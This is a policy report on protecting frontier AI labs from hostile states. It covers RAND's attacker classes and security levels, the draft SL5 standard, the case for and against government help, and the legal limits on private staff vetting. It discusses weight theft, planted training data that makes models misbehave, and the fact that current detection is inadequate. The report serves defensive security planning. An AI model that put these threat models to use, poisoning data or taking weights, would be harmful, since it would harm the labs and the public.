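# What AI labs cannot buy: the government's part in protecting them from hostile states

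## What it takes to protect an AI lab from a top state

Frontier labs, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, are companies that develop the most capable AI models. Governments care about these models for some of the same reasons customers do, and because a model that is good at hacking, biology or AI research has military and strategic uses. Foreign intelligence services therefore have reason to steal from the labs or sabotage them.

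A lab can buy a good deal of protection, such as engineers, guards and better buildings, but some protection requires government inputs, which are things only a government can supply or authorise. One example is a security clearance, an official decision, made after an investigation, that a person may see classified information. Another is secret knowledge of what an attacker is planning. Experts disagree about how much of the labs' protection requires such inputs, and the answer depends partly on how strong an attacker the labs must withstand.

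### What a state would want

The most obvious target is the model weights, the numbers a model has learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, explained that this makes theft attractive because training costs far more than running a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Lisa Thiergart pointed out in *Security*, a 2025 conference talk, that a thief also escapes the lab's monitoring and can strip out the safety training.

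Stolen weights give a state one model, which will age, but a stolen research method can improve every model the state trains afterwards, if it already has the chips, data and engineers to use it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold efficiency gain each year.

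Methods are also harder to guard than weights. Weights fill terabytes and can stay on a few servers, but a valuable method may take up only a few lines of code, and it is in documents, on screens and in the heads of everyone who works with it. The experts at RAND's workshop worried most about human intelligence, meaning recruitment, pressure and careless talk.

An attacker can also sabotage a lab, for instance through its training data. Labs take in huge amounts of outside data, and an attacker can plant material in it that makes the finished model misbehave. Thiergart argued that near-parity between American and Chinese labs raises the incentive to sabotage a rival, which was her answer to the common objection that securing American labs matters less if China is catching up anyway. Once AI systems do most AI research themselves, progress might come so fast that a lab knocked out for a few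 weeks could never recover its position. She conceded that nobody knows how long a delay would have to be to have that effect.

### RAND's two scales

Most discussion of lab security uses terms from a 2024 RAND report. The report ranks attackers in five classes by the resources behind a single operation and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to defend against the matching class.

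| Class | Who it includes | People and time | Budget | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyists | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 can likely stop them |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 can likely stop most |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months (insiders have less, but start with access) | Up to $1 million | SL3 can likely stop them |
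| 4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 can likely stop most |
| 5 | The few operations the most capable states care about most | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 could plausibly be claimed to stop most |

The last row describes a top state operation, which has a hundred times the people and a thousand times the money of the criminal groups in class 3. It also draws on resources outside the budget: infrastructure and access built up over decades, legal cover, and the ability to intercept communications. RAND warned against pricing such attacks as if each one started from nothing. A state develops its tools once and reuses them, so another operation costs far less than building the capability did. The billion-dollar budget does not indicate how much a defender would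 have to spend.

Insider threats appear in class 3 and at every higher level. An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, commits sabotage or helps an outsider.

To define the security levels, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, including six government security specialists and fourteen senior staff from frontier labs. They listed 38 ways to obtain model weights, in nine groups ranging from software flaws to bribery and tampering with suppliers. Experts rated how feasible each was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. The researchers then assigned each defensive measure to the lowest security level whose matching attacker scored above 1 on the attack it defends against, and adjusted the assignments after further rounds of expert comment.

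That procedure works best near the bottom of the scale. The experts largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do but disagreed about what states can do. Many of the national security specialists said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. SL5 is therefore a judgement about attacks that mostly stay secret, which may be why its definition uses "could plausibly be claimed" where the lower levels use "can likely". RAND thought it prudent to assume that, if this judgement is wrong, it underrates the attacker.

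A level also means little unless you know what it protects. The 2024 levels cover only the theft of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same attackers but wrote separate levels for research methods, and they note that a lab might sensibly aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

### What Security Level 5 demands

RAND described its security levels as benchmarks and did not write a standard. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025 within the Institute for Security and Technology, is now writing one. Thiergart leads the task force with Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, and the two wrote the first draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026, with four others. That draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), thanks the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former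 cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, among others, but cautions that being named does not signal endorsement.

The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028/2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to, but it does not want them to run at that level today. The date is based on its main concern, a lab close to automating AI research; OpenAI had announced that it expected automated researchers by 2028. Because secure buildings and new chips take years, the task force's draft covers only the measures with long lead times. It is written as additions to an existing catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST has since released its own draft of basic recommendations for AI data centres, which the law firm Wiley described in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

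The task force's draft divides the work into five streams. The first, network security, goes furthest beyond normal corporate practice. The computers that develop, train and run the protected models would have no connection to any outside network. Within that closed network, the weights would sit in smaller "weight enclaves" that run only code staff have tested and cryptographically signed. A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing bandwidth would prevent even an attacker who had beaten every other defence from moving the weights out quickly. For example, a one-terabyte file would take about three months to pass through a link capped at one megabit per second.

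Each enclave must fit within one facility, and any large transfer between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media. Labs that want to spread a training run across distant data centres might find it impossible or have to redesign how they train.

A bandwidth limit doesn't protect a method short enough to fit in an email. For such methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely on compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that no single employee has all of it. Their top level also includes travel restrictions, on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work, conditions that few people in the industry would associate with a research job.

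For physical security, Thiergart and colleagues borrow from the US government's rules for a SCIF, a room or building built and accredited for handling the most sensitive intelligence. They add TEMPEST standards, which are meant to stop equipment from leaking information through electromagnetic and similar emissions. For machine security, a protected model should stay encrypted everywhere except inside the AI chip running it, so that someone who controls the surrounding computer, or has stolen the hardware, still cannot read it. The chips now on sale do not fully provide this protection.

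The government's absence shows most in personnel security. An intelligence agency would use security clearances. The task force substitutes the SenL framework, a private five-tier staff vetting system modelled on clearances, and adds monitoring and a rule that two people must approve critical operations on the weights. Finally, supply chain security covers data as well as hardware. Labs would inspect components for tampering and hold everything that arrives from outside in a separate staging area until it had been screened for planted content.

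The authors acknowledge that some of these requirements only "approximate government security capabilities" and that private approaches may prove insufficient. Their main example is vetting. They consider SenL the strongest version of clearances that a company can feasibly run alone, but they leave open whether it is strong enough. If it is not, labs may need classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information, or new legal authority. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly concluded that some measures at the top levels for research methods might not be achievable without government help.

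Two more of the draft's open questions about reaching SL5 are unsolved research problems, which neither a bigger budget nor an official permit can solve on demand. One is whether anybody can reliably detect planted data that a skilled attacker has designed to escape detection; the draft describes today's best methods as inadequate. The other is whether any arrangement of encryption can make long-distance links safe from a top state. The draft does not offer government involvement as the answer to either.

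### Where the labs stand

Labs say little in public about their defences, for good reason, so estimates of their current security are rough. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were well behind. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a blog post from the same year, gives slightly lower figures. It puts Google DeepMind at SL2, by the company's own account, and OpenAI slightly above SL2, which is a guess.

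A year later, the estimate was slightly higher. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written some time after April 2026, puts the frontier labs at "broadly equivalent" to SL3, with a few SL4 measures in place. Anthropic, for instance, limits outgoing traffic, but it does so through its network, while SL4 requires the limits to be in hardware.

SL3 may overstate the security of the group as a whole. When Google DeepMind revised its safety framework in April 2026, it raised the bar for misuse risks only to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's SL2, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change. The same month, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at outside vendors had been using models beyond their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable, and that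 this had been possible for several weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* makes clear that nobody took weights. Using a model is much less serious than copying it, but SL3 is meant to protect against people who, like these contractors, have some legitimate access.

Anthropic has published more about its security plans than most labs. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) says current protections aim to keep it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights, which is not a claim about top states. The company has set a target date of July 2027 for a broad programme of hardening. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), it expects that it may one day face the world's best-resourced attackers, and it has been testing how it would work under extreme security. In May 2026, after early discussions, it was sceptical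 that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to find out how much such networks would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon. It had put little effort into the corresponding physical security.

No source in this literature places a lab at SL5. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an undated project page, says that current best practices fall short of that level and that, on the present course, the labs will probably automate AI research before they reach it. One way to express the shortfall is the dollar gap, which is the spending that a given level of protection would require minus what the labs spend now. It captures the whole shortfall only if the labs can buy everything they lack.

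## Three views of what the labs are missing

People who study lab security disagree about whether the labs can buy everything they lack. Some think the state has to provide part of the protection. Others think the labs are mainly short of money, time and will, and have passed up protection that any company could buy. Some also doubt whether government help is good enough, or cheap enough, to depend on. Many of the writers below hold more than one of these views.

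### Some protection can come only from the state

According to this argument, even a lab with unlimited money would lack important protections at the top of RAND's scale. A state can plant agents in a company and tamper with its suppliers, and the company cannot lawfully respond in kind. It may not spy on the foreign service targeting it, and it has no means of punishing a government.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) proposes a national programme to fill the gap, led from the White House and lasting two to three years. Its author, Sella Nevo, worked on RAND's 2024 report. Agencies would help to screen staff, share intelligence, test the labs' defences and build extremely secure data centres. Nevo wants the country to have the option of SL5 if it becomes strategically important, whether or not anyone uses it straight away.

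In his 2026 testimony to the House intelligence committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, David Feith said the labs face states with capabilities and intelligence "that no private company can match". *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, makes the same case and adds that the US government already helps defence contractors and other sensitive industries against foreign spies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) ties the need for intelligence and security agencies especially to the highest end of SL4 and to SL5.

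Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the starkest version of the claim in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He passed on an unnamed security expert's estimate that China could probably still steal the weights of a human-level AI, if that were its top priority, even after a lab had run a complete private crash programme. The expert thought that getting the chance below 10% would take more or less a government project. This is one person's judgement, and Aschenbrenner gave no method for it. He thought only the state had the authority to vet employees intensively, the threat of prison for leaking, the physical protection of military sites and the National Security Agency's (NSA's) knowledge of how states attack. But he thought private companies could probably defend themselves against ordinary economic espionage.

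Some writers think defence alone is not enough. Harris and Harris (2025) based *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the company Gladstone AI, on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and lab staff. They concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, though outsiders cannot check much of the evidence, which comes from interviews and is partly redacted. They wanted any national AI project to be tied from the start to operations that disrupt similar projects abroad, and no company could legally run such operations.

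Deterrence is a milder case of the same problem. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society which work on AI security mattered most. A national deterrence strategy came first, meaning clear policies to discourage states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. A lab can make theft difficult, but it can't make a foreign government expect sanctions afterwards. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to the labs, and they disclose that several recommendations could widen its market. That is a reason for caution about some of the recommendations, though not obviously about deterrence, which Irregular does not sell. The same experts judged an open library of security tools and guidance the most cost-effective project, and that requires no government power.

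The labs have said similar things. In *A blueprint for a federal framework* (2026), OpenAI counted classified intelligence and secure computing environments among the federal capabilities that no company can replicate, although it was arguing for American leadership in AI governance, not for protection. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Labs have some interest in believing this, because it shifts part of the blame and expense to others.

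In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (November 2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher went further, arguing that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. On that principle, the government would have to answer for a lab's weak defence even if the lab could have bought a better one.

### The labs could buy more than they do

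Nevo also gives the main economic reasons to think the labs have underspent. When someone compromises a company's AI systems, the company suffers only a fraction of the harm and everyone else bears the rest, which economists call an externality. Suppose a foreign adversary plants a backdoor, a hidden way into a system, for use in a future war. The backdoor doesn't reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to spend much on finding it. To take invented numbers, if a $200 million security measure would save the company $50 million in expected losses and the country $2 billion, a company looking only at its own accounts would reject it, even though the benefit to the country far exceeds the cost.

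Competition gives each lab a reason to delay investing in security, because a lab that invests heavily while its rivals do not will fall behind them. Aschenbrenner argued that a 10% slowdown might hurt one lab in its race with the others, but that the country would do much better if every lab worked at 90% speed and kept its secrets than if every lab worked at full speed and lost them.

The cost could be far higher than 10%. In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he admitted that the figure was not well calibrated. Ladish runs the non-profit Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic. He expected existing incentives to get companies to SL3, and perhaps a few to SL4, but no further.

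The 2026 estimates, which put the leading labs at about SL3 with a few SL4 measures, fit that prediction. They also make it hard to argue that missing government inputs are the main thing holding the labs back today. If those inputs matter mostly near the top of the scale, labs at SL3 can still buy many of the protections they lack.

Other evidence of neglect is more direct, though much of it is anecdotal. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that thousands of people had access to the labs' most important research secrets, with hardly any background checks, and that the labs kept material on easily hacked commercial services. He said the labs protected their secrets less well than quantitative trading firms, which mostly prevent leaks even though an hour's conversation could give away a firm's whole advantage. The comparison is useful for judging protection against rival companies, but less so against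 an intelligence service, which can threaten an employee's family.

*The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a cybersecurity startup called Hacktron got into OpenAI by taking control of two employee accounts. A lab should not need classified intelligence to keep out a startup. But the break-in shows only that some ordinary security was missing, and a lab that fixed all of its ordinary security might still fail to keep out a state.

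One former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that he thought the company's leaders understood the danger but did not care, because nobody would fire them for bad security, while they would lose their power and their chance at glory if they fell behind. He stressed that he was guessing.

Some protections take years to develop, even for a lab that wants them. Ladish cited a RAND suggestion that the research needed for SL5 might take as long as five years. According to Harris and Harris, the spending is hard to justify now because nobody accounts for the military value of future AI, and by the time that value is obvious, it will be too late to add the security. But a motivated company can expand its security quickly where it only needs to hire. Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen by early 2024.

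The main objection to this diagnosis is that companies already have good reasons to protect themselves. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, attributes this argument to the labs, their lobbyists and innovation-minded policymakers, who say the government can leave firms alone because they don't want a catastrophe or Chinese dominance of AI. Arnold, a political scientist, rejects the argument because he thinks the labs are already strategic sites under attack from rival intelligence services. He would impose federal vetting and government-audited data centres on those developing the highest-risk models. Nevo and Ladish accept that the incentives are real but say they are too weak. That seems the better reply, since the dispute is about how much companies will spend on security, not whether they will spend anything.

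People who explain the gap this way often want government involvement too, but they want the government to make rules or provide money. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026), OpenAI urged governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. If a rule binds every lab, none of them loses ground by obeying it. Gekker and colleagues would have the public pay for security measures that individual companies can't justify commercially. Under either arrangement, a lab can get much of its protection from ordinary suppliers, and a dollar figure for that part of the gap is roughly what it would cost to close.

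### Government help may not be worth relying on

The case for self-reliance is less developed than the other two. Most of its arguments come from people who list the dangers of government help but want it anyway, or from disputes about who may release and use AI models. Together, these arguments still amount to a serious position.

Ladish offered the fullest list of drawbacks and said that simply handing the problem to the government would be "a recipe for disaster". He thought governments had the best attackers but not the best defenders, who mostly work at technology companies. Government pay limits make it difficult to hire them away, and bureaucracy gets in the way of hard technical work. AI companies also understand their own systems better than any agency does, and Ladish expected AI to become an important tool of defence.

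He mentioned that foreign hackers have breached government agencies too. Earlier, spies passed on the design of the plutonium bomb from the Manhattan Project, the government programme that built the first atomic bomb, despite its military secrecy. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, several agencies split the counterintelligence work, the project could not be choosy about whom it hired, and its leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about stopping spies.

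A separate complaint is that governments have been slow. Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models became dangerous enough to need the strongest safeguards, governments would be ready to help put them in place. In February 2026 it acknowledged that government action on AI safety had moved slowly, and it separated the measures it would take regardless of what others did from those it recommended for the whole industry. That is a sensible way to plan if help may never arrive, though Anthropic still says government engagement is necessary.

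Government rules may also go out of date quickly. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* (2026) warns that a standard for releasing models could be irrelevant within months of being issued. Labs recover much of a model's enormous training cost in the first few months after release, so waiting for officials is expensive. The same concern applies to detailed security rules, but less to a warning that a particular employee is working for a foreign intelligence service, which a lab can use as soon as it arrives.

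RAND researchers who studied how the government might promote better security at AI companies cautioned about harms besides delay. They wrote that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, shut out small firms and harm American competitiveness. They also questioned whether self-regulation was adequate under competitive pressure, so their study only partly supports self-reliance.

The labs got a more vivid reason for caution in June 2026. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter that put export controls on two of its models. It could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too (Just Security, *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. By Rasser's count in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), two of the country's most capable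 models were unavailable for 18 days. Just Security adds that the letter revived fears of a crackdown on foreign AI staff, on whom the labs depend heavily.

By August the government was also developing a framework under which the labs would let an NSA-led group see models for up to thirty days before release. The White House said it would keep the framework secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) says the labs cooperated because they had probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

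None of this was about protecting labs from spies, but it matters here because an agency that supplies a lab with clearances or intelligence can also withdraw them. A company that has just lost access to its own models may not want to give officials another way to pressure it. However, the government imposed the June controls without needing any security partnership, so a lab that refuses help would still face that kind of pressure and would have less protection against everyone else.

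Ladish raised the more fundamental fear that a government could gain exclusive control over one of the most powerful technologies ever made, and abuse it. He accepted the risk because he saw no other way to secure the companies. Someone who thought abuse more likely, or Chinese theft less damaging, could reasonably prefer weaker protection.

A self-reliant lab could still welcome warnings from an agency, as long as none of its defences would fail if the agency were late. The SL5 Task Force has designed much of its draft standard this way, whatever its members think about government. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager would approve a secure building, a decision that government officials make for a real SCIF. Feith's proposal would make depending on the government less burdensome. He wants agencies to offer strategically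 important startups mostly voluntary assistance, with stronger obligations only for those that receive classified information, sensitive contracts or other government access.

### Four senses of "cannot buy"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "cannot". A lab may be unable to buy protection for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Why money is not enough | Example | What would help |
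|---|---|---|
| The law forbids private parties to do it | Testing a lab's defences by secretly compromising another company's software | New legal authority, or a government agency doing the work |
| The state holds it and gives it only by permission | Secret intelligence about who is targeting the lab | An agency's decision to share it |
| Sellers supply it only to customers the state authorises | Hacking tools made for governments | Authorisation to buy or use it |
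| It is on sale, or could be, but is too scarce or slow to get in time | AI chips with much stronger built-in protection | Money and orders placed years ahead |

Staff vetting shows how the legal sense causes confusion. Aschenbrenner says that only the government has the authority to vet employees intensively, and Ladish says that hiring laws restrict what companies can ask. Nevo agrees that the law may be an obstacle, but suggests exceptions to employment law, for which nuclear regulation offers a precedent. With such exceptions, a lab could pay for much of the screening itself. It may therefore be true both that only the government can do this vetting under present law and that labs could do it if Congress changed the law.

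Permission is different because the technology already exists and an official only has to approve its release. Nevo notes that the US government has withheld some anti-tamper technology, which protects hardware from people with physical access to it, because the technology is sensitive. Supporters of partnership would ask the agencies to release it, while supporters of self-reliance would pay engineers to invent a substitute. Both agree that labs cannot buy the government's version today, but they disagree about whether labs need it.

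If agencies licensed the technology to chosen manufacturers, as Nevo suggests, it would become a product with a restricted list of buyers. Some attack tools are already sold this way. NSO Group, a private Israeli company, sells software that can take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything. A lab that wanted to try the software against its own employees' phones could not buy it, even with a larger budget, because NSO sells only to governments.

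Delay causes the most confusion because people easily mistake it for a need for government involvement. Thiergart and colleagues say that chip security features take years to develop and that labs have to approach manufacturers while a chip is still being designed. The memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for instance, still depends on the computer's main processor, and the security guarantees of commercial chips don't cover physical attacks. Neither a lab nor a government can buy better chip security by next year at any price. Harris and Harris say that replacing Chinese-made data centre components with American ones would also take years, and that a national project using today's parts would inherit any hidden flaws.

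RAND's sentence about SL5, which Anthropic quoted, combines two of these senses. "Currently not possible" means that nobody can yet obtain it, while the expected help from the national security community is something agencies could grant or refuse. Anthropic adds that some safeguards are very hard for one company to adopt alone, though a lab may still be able to buy them. If the problem is that the lab would fall too far behind its rivals, a rule or a subsidy could solve it without secret intelligence or special powers.

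### The facts that would settle it

The three positions disagree about facts as well as terms. One open question is whether private vetting can stop insiders recruited by a top state. If it can, labs can buy a large part of what they now lack. If it can't, because stopping them requires government records or investigators, a lab could double its vetting budget and still hire such an insider.

It is also unclear how much intelligence agencies see that firms do not. The unpublicised attacks known to RAND's specialists suggest that agencies see a great deal more, but an agency with excellent sources in Beijing can still know little about the labs in San Francisco. Harris and Harris quote a former researcher who said that the government did not really know what was going on inside the labs. The value of an agency's intelligence to a lab would depend on how often it includes a warning specific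 enough to act on, and whether the agency can share that warning in time.

Better hardware could make some of these questions less important. If a chip could keep the weights secret even from someone holding it, labs would have to trust fewer technicians and could worry less about a stolen server. But if states can always find a way around the protection, labs will have to rely on trustworthy staff and secure buildings, and government vetting and protection may matter more. Aschenbrenner thought hardware encryption was necessary but warned against relying on it alone, because attackers regularly defeat it by measuring side effects such as power use or emissions.

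The threat of prison is often listed among the legal powers essential to protecting the labs, but it already exists in part. In January 2026 a jury convicted Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for taking more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI information. Google did not have to become a classified facility for him to be convicted. But a prosecution comes after the theft, and people who want new powers mostly want to prevent one. The useful test of a new power is whether it would stop attacks that contracts, existing criminal law and better monitoring would miss.

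Finally, a lab has to know how well the government would perform. Help that only the state can provide may still be of little use if it arrives a year late, or if accepting it drives away the engineers who keep the systems secure. Supporters of partnership usually compare today's labs with a competent and cooperative government, while sceptics compare a well-funded future lab with the government as it is. Either comparison can be made to favour the person making it. A fair one would compare the lab and the government in the same year.

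## Vetting staff with and without security clearances

The government's clearance procedure and the laws limiting what private employers can check are both public, so anyone can see what a lab's own vetting leaves out. It is much harder to tell how much the missing parts would help against a foreign intelligence service.

### How the government investigates

US clearances have three levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret), and an agency can also give a Top Secret holder access to particular compartments of intelligence. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, divides the process into six steps. It begins when an agency, or a contractor that already has clearance, makes a conditional job offer and sponsors the applicant; applicants cannot start it themselves.

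The applicant then completes a long questionnaire. The traditional version, the SF-86, covers homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and criminal history. Lying on it is a federal crime. In the third step, the agency checks credit, identity and citizenship and searches federal financial and law enforcement databases. Some agencies let people start work at this point on an interim clearance.

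The background investigation comes next. The government assigns each position to a tier, which determines what data investigators collect, according to its *PV Basics Fact Sheet*. For a Top Secret clearance, an investigator verifies the questionnaire, gathers records and interviews the applicant, their references and other contacts. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out more than 95% of federal background investigations.

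An adjudicator at the sponsoring agency then reads the file and decides whether the applicant is an acceptable risk. National guidelines known as SEAD 4 list what to weigh, including foreign influence, financial trouble and past handling of protected information. Some agencies also require a polygraph, medical exam or psychological exam. Two agencies can reach different decisions on the same facts because they have different missions and concerns.

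The last step continues for as long as someone holds a clearance. Clearance holders used to face a new investigation every five to ten years. Now an automated system continuously checks them against databases, and they fill in a new questionnaire every five years. They must also report worrying behaviour, including their own.

### What a company may do instead

A company can copy much of the government's vetting process. It can ask applicants for a detailed history, speak to their referees, search court records and, with consent, obtain a credit report. It can also log what employees do on its systems. But it has little access to government records. Walsh and colleagues list seven kinds of information used in the government's continuous checks, and a lab working alone could collect only some of them.

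| Continuous check | What a private employer can get |
|---|---|
| Credit | Credit reports, with the employee's consent |
| Public records | Mostly the same records |
| Criminal activity | Court records, but FBI files only where a statute allows it |
| Foreign travel | Whatever the employee reports |
| Suspicious financial activity | Nothing from banks' reports to the government, which are confidential |
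| Terrorism | No access to the government's intelligence |
| Agency-specific information | Nothing |

The restriction on FBI files is less strict than the one on intelligence. The FBI keeps criminal histories linked to fingerprints, and federal or state law lets certain employers, such as banks, check them. No such law exists specifically for frontier labs. They can pay for searches of court records, but these may miss offences in places that weren't searched.

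Criminal records are a poor guide to espionage. In *Stealth Stealing*, his testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Lyons (2026) pointed out that a technology company cannot tell whether a new employee draws a second salary from a programme linked to the Chinese military. No law obliges foreign organisations to disclose that they take part in state recruitment programmes. Lyons, a former CIA officer, co-founded a group that helps companies resist economic espionage, so he has a stake in the problem, but an ordinary background check seems unlikely to reveal such a salary. A government investigation might also miss it unless an agency already knew about the arrangement.

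The polygraph is the most obvious legal difference. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting that an applicant or employee take a lie detector test. Government employers are exempt. The Act's national-security exemptions also let federal agencies test some outsiders, including staff of certain defence and intelligence contractors. Since these exemptions cover tests by the government, a lab with a defence contract still could not test its own researchers.

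Two narrower exemptions might help a lab a little, though neither allows routine screening of the people who handle model weights. Private security firms may test applicants for jobs guarding certain sites important to national security or public safety, so a lab's guard contractor might qualify. An employer investigating a specific theft or act of industrial espionage may also ask an employee to take a test, if the employee had access and the employer has a reasonable suspicion.

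The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers background reports from outside agencies, mostly regulates procedure. An employer must tell candidates about the report, get their permission and warn them before using it against them. ACC Docket's *How Employers Can Mitigate Insider Threats*, an older guide for company lawyers, explains that these agencies generally cannot report arrests more than seven years old that did not lead to a conviction. That limit does not apply to jobs paying $75,000 or more, which would cover most research posts at a frontier lab. The Act also lets a federal agency, but not a private employer, withhold the warning when it would endanger a national security investigation.

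Discrimination law limits how a lab can use what it learns from vetting. According to ACC Docket, under federal guidance employers who reject people over past convictions should show that the conviction matters to the job, and consider how serious and how old it is. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination, has a national security exception, but it applies only when a federal statute or executive order imposes security requirements on the post and the person has lost or failed to get a clearance. A lab that turned someone down after its own investigation would meet neither condition.

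Immigration law also bars most employers from preferring US citizens over permanent residents or refugees unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A lab that wants government-grade security therefore cannot adopt the government's citizenship rule on its own initiative.

State law also affects the labs because most have their headquarters in California. The state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires an employer that commissions an outside investigation to describe its scope, get the candidate's written consent and offer them a copy of the report. Lyons, quoted in Just Security, complains that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, since an employer should not show a candidate its counterintelligence assessment. A lab could avoid many of these duties by employing its own investigators, although California usually entitles the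 candidate to copies of any public records the investigators collect.

Monitoring staff after they are hired raises separate problems. The California Privacy Rights Act lets employees ask what personal information a company holds about them, with exceptions. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans, and people can sue companies that don't. That could complicate the use of biometric doors, which RAND recommends for high-risk areas at its fourth level of protection for research methods. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* lists whether it is feasible to monitor staff in California and Illinois as unresolved.

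### Why a lab cannot buy clearances

A lab that wants government clearances for the staff who handle its weights can't simply order them as it would order background checks. The company first needs a facility clearance, a government decision that it is eligible for access to classified information or for a classified contract. Under the federal rules for contractors, a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company and show a legitimate government need for the access. Its key managers must also get clearances, and it must satisfy officials that foreign owners do not have too much influence over it, which could be awkward for a lab with large foreign investors.

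A company with a facility clearance may request security clearances only for employees who need classified access for their work, and the rules forbid it to build up a reserve of cleared staff. These rules are poorly suited to protecting AI, because model weights are normally a company's commercial property, however valuable they are to a foreign state. An engineer who guards the weights every day but never sees a government secret doesn't qualify for a clearance. A lab with a defence contract can request clearances for the people who need them for that contract, but not for other employees who can copy its newest model.

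Companies without classified contracts have another, narrower route to clearances. *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, cites a 2010 executive order on sharing classified information with private-sector organisations. Under that order, an agency can clear a company's security chief to hear about a threat, but the order was not designed to screen hundreds of researchers.

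A lab's closest substitute for buying a clearance is to hire someone who recently held one, since that person has at least passed an investigation. But the government does not keep checking people indefinitely after they leave cleared work, and few former intelligence staff can also train a frontier model.

### The private substitute

The SL5 Task Force designed its SenL framework to address this problem. In the March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, a lab assigns every position to one of five tiers based on its access to protected models and critical systems, and reviews the assignment each year. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a version of the government's questionnaire that relies on sources a company may lawfully use. The other requirements become stricter with each tier.

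| Tier | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Baseline checks for ordinary corporate access, a standard confidentiality agreement and rescreening every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | Similar agreements, with periodic criminal checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the employee and referees, notice of travel and acceptance of the two-person rule |
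| SenL-5 | The same interviews for custodians of the weights, plus intensive monitoring, restrictions after leaving and rescreening every 13 months |

A change of role or a warning from the monitoring system also triggers rescreening. Comparing SenL's 13 months with the government's five-year questionnaire makes SenL look better than it is, because the government searches its own databases between questionnaires. A lab may rescreen someone every year and keep missing the same information. The restrictions on former custodians might also be hard to enforce in California, which generally bans agreements that stop people from working for a competitor.

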